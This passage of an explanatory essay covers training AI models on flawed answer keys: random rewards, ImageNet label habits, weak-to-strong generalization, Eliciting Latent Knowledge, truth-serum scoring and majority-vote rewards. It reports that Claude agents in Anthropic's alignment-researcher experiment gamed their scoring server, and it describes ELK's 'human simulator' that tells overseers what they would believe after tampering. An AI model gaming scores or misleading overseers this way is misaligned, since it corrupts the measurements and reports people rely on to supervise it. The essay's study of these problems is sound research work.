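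Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with mistakes people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably help, because it assumes that errors are random. It failed on the math problems even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

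Some models improve even when the rewards are random. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the math test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama models gained little or got worse. Memorization may explain part of this. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorized answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness, and treats the gains as a sign of ability the model already had. A higher score after training on a key therefore doesn't show that the key was good enough.

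### The habits of ImageNet's labelers

Models had learned to reproduce an answer key's quirks long before these experiments. ImageNet, for years the main test of image recognition, gives each picture one label from a list of 1,000, even if the picture contains several of the listed objects. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each category and asked people whether each picture contained an object of that category, so nobody compared the label with the alternatives.

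Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had people judge labels proposed by several models alongside the original ones, and accepted every label that fit the image. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

The "desktop computer" category helps explain some of the missing half. Most of these pictures also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognized everything and picked one valid label at random would match the original label 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which of the valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since the preferred label may name the most prominent object. But ImageNet also has separate "sunglass"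 and "sunglasses" categories, and learning which pictures got which label teaches a model nothing useful.

When one of the best models disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two, they usually supported the model. Training on the original labels had taught these models some of the labelers' habits, but also enough about the pictures to correct many of the labelers' mistakes.

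### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this mixture directly. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how far the student had risen from its teacher's level toward the level it reached with correct labels:

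gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student with correct labels 90%, it has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model taught by a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their assistants, students recovered about 10%.

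The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the two was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it kept fitting the teacher's labels. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

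The predictability of the label errors mattered as much as their number. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. The student did far better than its labels when the errors were random, but barely better when it could reproduce them exactly. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's opinion to every question, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and was only 4.6% even with the confidence term.

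Later theory offers several explanations for the students' success. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a line of work in which a student surpasses its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training long enough to fit them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger constraints on the student and early stopping among the proposed causes. It then studies a simple case without any of these, where the number of examples the teacher labels matters. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to predict which of the teacher's labels to believe. It notes that students generally still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident mistakes do much more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones.

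The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit their attempts to a server for scoring, feedback that nobody would have without correct labels. Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the score in ways it hadn't anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production.

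### Predicting what people would say

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, argues that human answers may be the wrong thing to train on once a system knows more than the people answering. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have tracked the theft internally, but the people see nothing wrong.

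The people want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the system knows, but they can check its answers only in cases they understand. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the system's knowledge into plain language. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only after tampering like the thief's, which the training examples don't cover. If the examples include a few cases that fooled the people, the human simulator scores higher, for the same reason that forgetting the last day earned full marks in the earlier example.

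The report considers many remedies, such as a preference for simpler or faster reporters, and for each one describes a situation in which it would fail. For example, a preference for simpler reporters would fail if simulating a person were simpler than translating the concepts of a very alien system. The report sets a worst-case standard, so these situations only have to be possible, even if they are unlikely.

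One reply is that models are unlikely to learn the errors in a flawed key. John Wentworth had earlier suggested that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", concepts that people could recognize, which would make it easier to translate what a network knows into human terms. The results of Burns and colleagues give this some support, since larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But the team warns against relying on that result. Their students' training data included little about how small models err, whereas a future system will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think and may predict human mistakes easily. The students' earlier training also included many correct human answers, so the knowledge they needed may have been unusually easy to bring out.

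Another reply is to avoid human answers. A 2022 method by Burns, Ye and colleagues looks in a model's internal activity for a signal that behaves like truth, in that the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many other signals pass this test, including whether a character mentioned in the prompt would agree with the statement. The method can therefore still find a form of human simulator, which tracks what someone would believe instead of what is true.

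### Scoring answers without a key

Economists have looked for ways to reward good answers when nobody has a key. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec has each person answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

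Suppose 60% of a group say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% say Canberra, but they know the popular misconception and expect 70% to say Sydney. The average prediction, taken as a geometric mean, is about 81% for Sydney and 16% for Canberra. Sydney would win a majority vote, but it is less common than predicted and scores −0.30. Canberra is more common than predicted and scores 0.95.

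Prelec proved that, in a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, honest answers give each person the best expected score if the others are honest too. This is because someone who holds an opinion takes it as a sign that the opinion is more common than other people think. But honest answers can still be wrong. The method picks out the right capital only because the people who know it also know about the mistake others make.

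Scoring answers by how much more common they are than predicted fails when respondents share an error. If everyone names Sydney as Australia's capital and expects everyone else to, Sydney scores zero and nothing indicates a problem. Now suppose three of ten language models learned the same falsehood from one web page, and the ten predict on average that only 10% will repeat it. The falsehood is three times as common as predicted, so it outscores a true answer that all ten predicted would be common.

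Peer prediction, a related family of methods, rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. If one model's answer raises the forecast probability that a second model will say "Canberra" from 50% to 80%, and the second model does say it, the first earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. This works when the truth is the main thing the two answers have in common, but models trained on much the same text have many other things in common. That is also why the nine judges mentioned earlier were worth only about two independent votes.

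*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Scores tended to be higher in subjects where the models were more accurate, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones across 85 subjects. The paper uses size as a stand-in for reasoning quality, which is reasonable within one model family but doesn't establish that any particular answer is right. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) proposes a simpler scheme in which models rank one another's anonymized answers. Anonymity prevents open favoritism, but models with the same misconception will still rank answers that contain it higher.

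The simplest substitute for an answer key in training is the model's own majority vote. The model answers a problem many times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that frequent answers are mostly right, rare ones are mostly wrong, and most of the misleading rewards come from answers of intermediate frequency.

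A key built from a model's majority answers can be wrong most of the time and still give mostly correct rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a problem, and the most common one appears three times. That answer becomes the key, so those three responses are wrongly rewarded, but the other five correctly get no reward.

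This protection wears off as training makes the model more consistent. Once all eight answers repeat the same mistake, all eight rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe another run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a similar collapse and attributes it to the wrong majority answers, because performance stayed stable when the researchers left those out.

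Checking a few answers against something other than the model can prevent this. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, models earned rewards only if a Lean proof supported the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 after training on a correct key.
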